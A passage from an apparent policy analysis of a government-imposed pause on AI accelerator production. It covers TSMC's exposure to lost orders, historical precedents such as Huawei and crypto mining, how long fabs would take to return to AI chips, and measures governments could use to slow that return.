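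In one earlier case, the chip's designer bore the loss from a government restriction. When the US government began to require export licences in 2025 for Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had agreed to buy. The loss fell on Nvidia because the rule restricted sales of the finished chip, while its suppliers could still deliver what it had ordered.

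A production halt would be different, since TSMC would be the company unable to deliver. In many legal systems, a new law that forbids performance releases both sides from the contract, and the customer can reclaim money paid for goods it will not receive. A contract can set different terms, and TSMC's contracts with its AI customers are not public. If they follow the general rule, TSMC would lose the orders and might have to return the prepayments.

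Even a contract that required Nvidia to pay might be worth little in a long pause, because its data-centre business produced 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The rest of its revenue was $8.2 billion, or about $33 billion a year, which is a sixth of what it owes suppliers in its next financial year.

TSMC could survive the loss more easily than most of its suppliers. At the end of 2025 it held NT$2.8 trillion in cash, enough to cover more than two years of its manufacturing, research and administrative costs, excluding depreciation. Substrate makers and packaging contractors that have built lines for Nvidia have no such reserve.

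A customer that has paid to reserve N3 wafers, rather than to have a particular chip made, might claim them during the pause. Nvidia, for example, could use some for gaming chips or processors, or try to sell its reservation to a phone company. Governments would have to decide whether to suspend such reservations or let AI companies keep them, because phone makers would not port designs to a line that another company still had the right to use.

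### When TSMC lost large orders before

TSMC has lost large groups of orders at least three times since 2018. In the figures below, an AI halt removes 60% of N3 orders and half of N5 orders, as assumed earlier.

| Case | Orders lost | Who replaced them | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 2018 | about 5–10% of TSMC's revenue | phone and processor companies, mostly on N7 | less than a year |
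| Huawei, 2020 | 14% of revenue, on 2019 figures | Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek | no fall in quarterly revenue |
| N7, 2022–2023 | half of N7's revenue, or 15% of TSMC's | a mixture of smaller products | about two years, and only partly |
| AI halt, 2026 | about a third of wafer revenue | the markets in the combined estimate | more than three years on the middle estimates |

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, accounting for 14% of its revenue. In May 2020 the United States barred foundries that used American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries to the company in September. Yet TSMC's revenue rose from $12.1 billion in the third quarter of 2020 to $12.7 billion in the fourth and $12.9 billion in the first quarter of 2021. Huawei bought mainly advanced chips, so its share of N7 and N5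 revenue must have been well above 14%, but TSMC has not published that figure.

Other customers were already waiting for the capacity. Apple was launching its first N5 iPhones, AMD needed N7 wafers for new consoles, and the pandemic had increased computer sales. People who could no longer buy a good Huawei phone bought other phones, many of which contained TSMC chips. The rule moved demand from one TSMC customer to others, whereas a halt on accelerators would ban the product no matter who designed it.

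The fall in N7 use is a closer comparison, because no other customers were waiting for the capacity. Phone and PC sales dropped after the pandemic, and the newest products were moving to N5. Revenue from N7 fell from roughly $5.4 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2023. TSMC expected chips for wireless connections and other specialised uses to fill the lines over several years. In 2025 N7 brought in 14% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC (2026), or about $4.3 billion a quarter. That was still a fifth below its level in mid-2022, even though prices had risen and AI companies were buying networking chips.

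Cryptocurrency mining shows how quickly a speculative market can disappear. TSMC put its revenue from mining chips at $350 million to $400 million in the third quarter of 2017, a little under 5% of the total, and analysts thought the share had reached about 10% by early 2018. Then the price of bitcoin collapsed. TSMC's revenue fell from $9.4 billion in the last quarter of 2018 to $7.1 billion in the next, though weak phone sales and a batch of contaminated resist also contributed. Revenue was back at $9.4 billion by the third quarter of 2019, mainly because of N7, whereas most mining chips had used an older node. Mining orders collapsed again in 2022, but that loss is hard to separate from the overlapping fall in N7.

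An AI halt would remove more than twice the share of TSMC's business that the loss of Huawei did. It would also affect almost every large buyer of AI chips at once, along with the memory and packaging companies, so few of the usual replacement customers would be growing. The shortage of phone processors would help fill the fabs in the first few months, but it is much smaller than the lost AI orders.

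### Whether advanced chipmaking can pay for itself without AI

Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025) that the industry now depends on AI. He writes that each new process costs more to develop and brings a smaller gain in performance, and that customers outside AI do not want to pay for it. He thinks the AI boom postponed this problem. In his view, the special features of AI processors have few other uses, and if the boom ended, advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable unless the industry found other buyers or cut its costs.

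Kumar wrote about a commercial bust in July 2025, when he thought AI progress might already be stalling. It did not stall, and TSMC has since become more dependent on AI. A legally imposed pause would cause the loss of demand he feared.

The phone business is the best evidence that orders for civilian chips can fill leading-edge fabs. Kundojjala and colleagues describe how TSMC committed $10 billion in 2013 to build 20-nanometre capacity for Apple, when the return was uncertain. Apple increased its annual spending at TSMC from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, and took more than half of the early output of every new node from 20 nanometres to N3. TSMC invested $98 billion from 2019 to 2022, mostly before the AI boom.

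That is about $25 billion a year, compared with the $60 billion or more that TSMC plans to spend in 2026. Revenue from phones funded new nodes when nodes were cheaper, but that does not prove it could fund the next ones at the present pace. TSMC would also have other income, though. If it lost a third of its wafer revenue and nearly all its CoWoS revenue, it would still take in roughly $110 billion to $120 billion a year, slightly less than in 2025, when it invested $41 billion.

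Kumar's argument therefore applies more strongly to future nodes than to TSMC's existing fabs. TSMC has already paid for most of its N3 machines, so it can earn money by running them at any price above variable cost. But it needs a profit to develop and build the next node, which limits how far it can cut prices to fill its current lines.

In the early years, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, Apple reportedly offered TSMC a gross margin of 40%, compared with TSMC's company-wide 60% in 2025. At a 40% margin, an N3 wafer would sell for $13,000 to $18,000. A price of $15,000 would bring in orders for about 210,000 extra wafers a year if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and about 480,000 if it is 2. Without a subsidy, TSMC would probably have to choose between filling N3 with civilian chips and earning the margins that once paid for new nodes.

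## Switching back to AI chips after a pause

A redirected N3 fab could probably deliver accelerators at the former rate five to nine months after governments lifted a ban, if chipmakers had kept their masks and maintained the CoWoS packaging and HBM lines. Otherwise it would take between ten months and nearly four years, depending on what they had changed. An idle fab would return to accelerator production almost as quickly as a redirected one. Removing packaging and HBM equipment would therefore slow the return more than leaving the wafer lines idle, for governments that want that.

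### How wafers moved from phones to AI in 2026

A return to AI production would take wafers away from phones. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues examined a similar shift, estimating how many accelerators TSMC could make if AI companies took over part of the 437,000 N3 wafers that phones were due to use that year.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | or TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
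|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The first Rubin figure is low only because it is rounded to 0.1 million. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, 21,850 wafers would make 140,000. Each wafer could instead make about 510 working phone processors, so one Rubin uses as much wafer capacity as about 80 phone processors.

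TSMC's revenue shows how fast the balance has changed. The shares for the first two quarters come from TSMC's April and July calls, and those for the third come from Market Business News.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $21.9 billion (61%) | $26.5 billion (66%) | $31.8 billion (68%) |
| Smartphones | $9.3 billion (26%) | $8.8 billion (22%) | $9.8 billion (21%) |

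Between the first quarter and the third, quarterly revenue from high-performance computing grew by about $10 billion while phone revenue hardly changed, so most of AI's gain must have come from new capacity and higher prices. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that N3 output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June, compared with press estimates of 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025. If those numbers are right, AI could have grown on N3 without taking any wafers from phones.

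Some capacity did move, though. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, akıllı telefon çip talebindeki düşüş nedeniyle 4nm hatlarını 3nm'ye dönüştürüyor* cites unnamed Taiwanese sources who claim that MediaTek and Qualcomm cut production of 4-nanometre phone chips by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, or 15 to 20 million chips, and that TSMC is converting the lines to 3 nanometres. Chen reports that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design company, received more N3 capacity after Amazon taped out more AI chips.

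A full return to AI chips would be a bigger change than any of these. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 to rise by 26 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, which at present capacity is 400,000 to 550,000 wafers a year. After a pause, AI companies would want about a million wafers a year back at once.

### Whether TSMC puts AI customers first

How easily AI companies could reclaim the wafers depends partly on how TSMC chooses between customers. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC puts AI customers first. Wei denied this on TSMC's April call, but when an analyst asked which products justified three more N3 fabs, Wei answered that it was "still the HPC AI applications".

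The two accounts are compatible if phone makers gave up wafers they no longer wanted. Wei said in April that expensive memory had weakened the phone and PC markets somewhat, which fits the reported cuts by MediaTek and Qualcomm. This weakness does not explain Apple's shortage, since Apple wanted more N3 wafers than it could get.

Maruccia relays a third account, from DigiTimes, that TSMC gives much of its N3 capacity to Apple and Nvidia because they are large and consistent customers. Intel and AMD get less, and Broadcom is struggling to increase production. Broadcom's difficulty, even though it designs AI chips, suggests that the size and reliability of a customer's orders probably matter more to TSMC than what the chips are for. AI companies now place many of the largest orders.

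Phone makers might be less willing to give up wafers after a pause than they were in 2026, when the high price of memory reduced their sales. Switching production lines from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ordinary memory would have made memory cheap again, so AI companies would have to outbid phone makers that wanted to keep their capacity.

### The return lag in four cases

The return lag is a sum much like the one for changing to civilian chips, except that accelerators also need HBM. Memory makers can produce HBM while TSMC processes the logic wafers, so only the slower of the two counts:

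return lag = line refit + design and masks + (processor wafers or HBM, whichever is slower) + packaging and test

Companies do not publish most of these times, so the table relies on assumptions. A processor wafer takes three to five months, as before. HBM takes four to six months, with about three in the DRAM fab and the rest in stacking and testing. CoWoS packaging and the final test take one to three months.

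| Months | Masks kept, packaging and HBM lines maintained | Masks kept, packaging and HBM lines converted | New accelerator design needed | N3 lines moved to another node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line refit | none | 9–18 | none | 6–12 |
| Design, masks and prototypes | none | none | 18–36 | none |
| Processor wafers or HBM | 4–6 | 4–6 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Packaging and test | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| **Return lag** | **5–9** | **14–27** | **22–44** | **10–20** |
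| Slowest step | HBM production | refit | design | line conversion |

Suppose everything was kept during the pause and governments lift the ban on 1 January. That day, TSMC starts Rubin wafers in place of phone wafers, and SK hynix starts HBM wafers. The processor dies are ready between April and June, and the HBM stacks between May and July. Finished accelerators reach customers at the full rate between June and October. Amazon's Trainium3 schedule had about half a year between the first wafers and large deliveries, which suggests that this timeline is realistic.

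Making phone chips would help by keeping N3's engineers in practice and its defect rate low. Large dies might still reveal problems that hadn't shown up on small ones. TSMC would need trained staff for the packaging lines again, but it could hire and train them while the wafers were in the fab.

**If packaging and HBM lines had been converted**, refitting them would take an estimated 9 to 18 months (see table), assuming the companies had stored the specialised machines and still had room for them. Samsung's conversion of an old NAND fab to DRAM, a different job of similar size, is taking more than a year. Memory makers etch the holes for HBM's copper connections partway through making the wafer, so they could not make HBM in volume until the etching machines were back. TSMC could make and store processor wafers in the meantime, but the HBM supply would still limit the number of accelerators.

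Chipmakers might need a new accelerator design after the pause, either because governments allowed only accelerators with built-in monitoring or because AI companies decided that a Rubin several years old was no longer worth buying. The estimate is 12 to 24 months for design, one or two months for masks, two to four for prototype wafers and three to six for testing them. If engineers could finish the design during the pause, the lag would fall to 10 to 20 months. Companies could sell the old design while they waited, unless the new rules forbade it.

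**Lines moved to another node.** DonanımHaber reports that 80% to 90% of the 4-nanometre machines also work for 3 nanometres, but the conversion can still take 6 to 12 months. The table assumes that converting a line back to N3 takes equally long. Converting from N2 would probably take longer because its transistors are different. But Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips to move to N2 after N3, and AMD's newest accelerators already use N2 for some dies. If companies had accelerator designs ready for N2, TSMC could leave the line on N2 and start making the accelerators at once.

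Building a fab takes longer than nearly all of this. Wei told investors in April that construction takes two to three years and increasing production takes another one to two, or three to five years in total. Only the slower estimates for a new accelerator design fall within that range.

Finished accelerators also need data centres to house them. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the buildings and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. If the pause had also stopped data-centre construction, TSMC might hold back wafers until the sites were ready, and AI computing power would grow more slowly than fab capacity allowed.

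### Accelerators lost to a two-year pause

The number of accelerators that a pause prevents is:

accelerators forgone = yearly output × (pause length + return lag)

There seems to be no reliable public count of yearly accelerator output, so this estimate assumes a round one million N3 wafers a year, all used for Rubins, which would yield 6.4 million Rubins. This leaves out accelerators made on N5 but overstates N3 accelerator output, because some AI wafers become host processors and networking chips. If output takes five months to resume after a two-year pause, 29 months of production are lost, or about 15.5 million Rubins (6.4 million × 29/12).

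| What happens to the fabs | Return lag in months | Rubins forgone in a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected, with all AI lines maintained | 5–9 | 15–18 million |
| Idled but maintained | 7–15 | 17–21 million |
| Redirected, with N3 lines moved to another node | 10–20 | 18–23 million |
| Redirected, with packaging and HBM lines converted | 14–27 | 20–27 million |
| Redirected, with a new accelerator design needed | 22–44 | 25–36 million |
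| Dismantled, then rebuilt | 36–60 | 32–45 million |
| Kept making AI chips, which governments store | none | none, with 12.8 million released at the end |

The row for idled fabs is based on the assumption that restarting the machines and checking their output takes two to six months. This differs little from redirection, so the objection that redirection allows a fast return applies almost equally to idling. An idled fab that had lost its engineers would take longer, perhaps as long as the one or two years a new fab needs to build up production.

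If the chips were stored rather than dismantled, the pause would delay their use without reducing their number, and 12.8 million of them would become available on the day it ended. Installing them would take much longer. At about 2 kilowatts each with cooling, they would need 26 gigawatts of electricity.

A million wafers of Nvidia's older B200 chips would contain about 73 million H100-equivalents of computing power before accounting for defects. At that rate, a pause with the shortest return lag would prevent the production of roughly 180 to 200 million H100-equivalents. This is probably an underestimate, because the newer Rubin chips should deliver more computing power per wafer.

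The formula treats output as constant, but AI companies would probably have used 1.3 to 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2027 without a pause, so the true loss could be 50% larger. However, in the cases with a long refit, some accelerators would arrive before the lines reached their full rate. The formula ignores these accelerators, which would reduce the loss.

If governments let companies finish the accelerators they had already started when the pause began, and all the AI lines were maintained, those chips would roughly offset the output lost during the lag in switching back. The pause would then prevent the production of 12.8 million Rubins, or two years of output.

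### What the new N3 fabs would add

TSMC is building more N3 capacity, and civilian orders might help keep that capacity in use until AI companies wanted it. Wei said in April that TSMC does not normally expand a node once it has reached its planned size. TSMC made an exception for N3 because of AI and announced three new fabs. According to 聯合新聞網, it added a fourth in October.

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
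|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC has not said how many wafers each of the four fabs will make. If each made 30,000 a month, together they would add 1.4 million a year, more than AI now uses on N3. If all of that capacity went to AI after a pause, the fabs could make another 9 million Rubins a year.

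Civilian orders alone would give TSMC no commercial reason for that expansion, because the middle estimate of civilian demand would fill only about two-fifths of the capacity that AI would leave empty by the third year. TSMC could also change its plans. Wei said in July that the schedule for its American investments depended mostly on the market and on customers' demand.

The Arizona building is already complete and TSMC is installing machines there, so that fab would probably open anyway. The additional Tainan fab and the one in Japan are further off and would be easier to delay. Governments that subsidised redirected wafers could make the subsidy conditional on adding no N3 capacity, because otherwise they might pay for fabs that later make accelerators.

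Existing N3 lines have better prospects. An analyst on the April call pointed out that N3 production began in late 2022, so TSMC will have fully depreciated some of the machines by 2027. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that margins on older nodes are generally very high once that happens. Without depreciation, the full cost of an N3 wafer falls to about $6,100, below the $8,000 to $12,500 at which TSMC might sell a million extra wafers by the third year. TSMC could therefore run its older N3 machines profitably on civilian orders, although the new fabs would still have to earn back what they cost.

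N2 may be a larger source of future AI capacity than the new N3 fabs. In April Wei attributed demand for N2 to both phones and AI, and in July he reported strong interest from both markets in its successor, A14. Phone makers would keep buying capacity on these nodes during a pause because they want the newest process for their best phones. AI companies with suitable designs could compete for that capacity when the pause ended.

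### The argument over a fast return

Being able to switch back quickly makes a pause easier to accept. TSMC keeps its engineers, its suppliers keep some of their orders, and AI companies can expect to get their capacity back. A government that doubts the danger might agree to a halt it could reverse within a year, but refuse one that would set its chip industry back five years.

Being able to switch back quickly would also make it easier to end a pause. Researchers might find a safe way to train stronger models, or governments might conclude that they had been wrong to stop. In either case, each further month without production would mean about 530,000 fewer Rubin accelerators. A quick switch would also let members of an agreement respond sooner if a country outside it began to make large numbers of accelerators.

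The same speed would help a government that broke the agreement. It would wait months for new accelerators instead of years, and its rivals would know that. Each side might therefore keep designs, HBM stocks and customer orders ready in case the other withdrew first, which would shorten the lag further. AI companies would also have a stronger reason to lobby for an early end to the pause if they could see fabs capable of making accelerators producing phone chips instead.

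This objection is weaker while production remains spread across countries. TSMC's leading-edge fabs are mostly in Taiwan, and two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean. Neither the United States nor China could restart the whole supply chain alone, although the United States could put strong pressure on both allies. Inspectors at a fab would also have several months' warning, because it takes that long to turn the first accelerator wafers into finished chips.

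A government that withdrew from a pause would not have to wait for new chips if it could seize the AI accelerators already in its data centres. Some supporters of a production halt expect it to delay dangerous AI by a few years at most, because the installed accelerators may be enough to build it. In a short pause, control of those accelerators matters more than what the fabs are producing.

Keeping the lines ready creates little extra danger in a short pause but much more in a long one. If accelerators last about five years, most of the recent ones will still work after two years, but few will after eight. By then, a government that wanted to train a large model would need new chips, and the return lag would largely determine how soon it could start.

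The danger of a surge in chip production after the pause depends mainly on new capacity. If AI companies took 86% of today's N3 capacity, the share that Chiam and colleagues forecast for 2027, instead of just under 60%, they would gain 2.7 to 3.5 million Rubins a year. At that rate, they would need four to seven years to make up for the 15 to 18 million lost in a two-year pause. With all four new fabs also at full output, they could make up the loss in about a year and a half. A limit on new fabs would therefore do more to prevent a surge than a rule about what existing fabs make.

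### Measures to slow a return

Governments could add delay on purpose. The table compares the main options with a return lag of five to nine months.

| Measure | Extra delay | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the masks | 0–2 months | about $20 million per mask set | TSMC can make them again from the design files |
| Store packaging and HBM machines away from the fabs | about 9–18 months | transport, storage and refitting | the owner can bring them back |
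| Destroy those machines | two to three years | several billion dollars | other companies may have similar lines |
| Sign long civilian contracts | the notice period, for contracted wafers only | less flexibility for TSMC and its customers | most of the freed capacity would have no contract |
| License AI wafers in stages | set by governments | inspection | a government that withdraws can ignore the limits |

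Destroying masks is cheap and easy to inspect, but it would do little to hinder a return to AI chips. TSMC could remake the masks in a month or two, and much of that time would overlap with memory makers' production of HBM. Replacing fifty mask sets would cost about $1 billion, which Nvidia could easily afford.

Deleting the design files as well would force companies to start from a new design, with a lag of 22 to 44 months. But files are easy to copy, so inspectors could never be sure that a chip company had deleted them all. Any agreement that allowed companies to replace worn-out accelerators would also have to let them keep some of the files and masks.

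Removing packaging and HBM machines would delay a return to AI chips much more and do little harm to civilian production, since few civilian chips need large interposers or HBM. The machines are also large enough for inspectors to count.

TSMC's recent expansion gives a rough idea of how long it would take to rebuild its CoWoS packaging lines if governments destroyed them. Its CoWoS capacity was due to rise by about 40,000 to 55,000 wafers a month during 2026, reaching 120,000 to 130,000. At that pace, building capacity for 125,000 wafers a month from nothing would take between two and a quarter and just over three years. If TSMC kept a tenth of the capacity to make replacement accelerators, rebuilding the rest would take two to three years.

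Suppliers might work faster if they had prepared, since packaging machines are simpler than EUV scanners. Governments would also have to apply the rule to packaging contractors and Intel's EMIB lines, or production would move there. The owners of the destroyed equipment, which is worth billions, would expect compensation. Storing the machines under international seal would cost less, but it would work only against a government that could not get to the warehouse.

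A phone company with a five-year contract for wafers could refuse to give them up when the pause ended, which would slow the switch back to AI chips. But the contract would also help fill the fabs, because the company would be more willing to port designs to N3 if it knew its capacity was secure.

However, contracts can cover only the wafers that civilian customers want, which amount to less than half of the freed capacity even in the third year. TSMC could switch the rest to AI immediately.

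AI companies could also pay phone makers to release their wafers. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the 6.4 Rubins from one wafer would bring Nvidia $256,000, while the wafer itself costs about $19,500. Even after paying for HBM and packaging, Nvidia could probably offer a phone maker several times the wafer's price. The contracts would therefore not cause much delay unless governments forbade such deals during the notice period.

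Governments could issue staged licences that let TSMC start a fixed number of AI wafers each quarter, and raise the number gradually. If they allowed 25% of the former rate at first and added 25 percentage points every six months, wafer starts would return to the former rate after 18 months. Compared with an immediate return, AI companies would lose nine months' production, or 4.8 million Rubins. The fabs would lose no equipment, and governments could stop the increase if new models proved dangerous.
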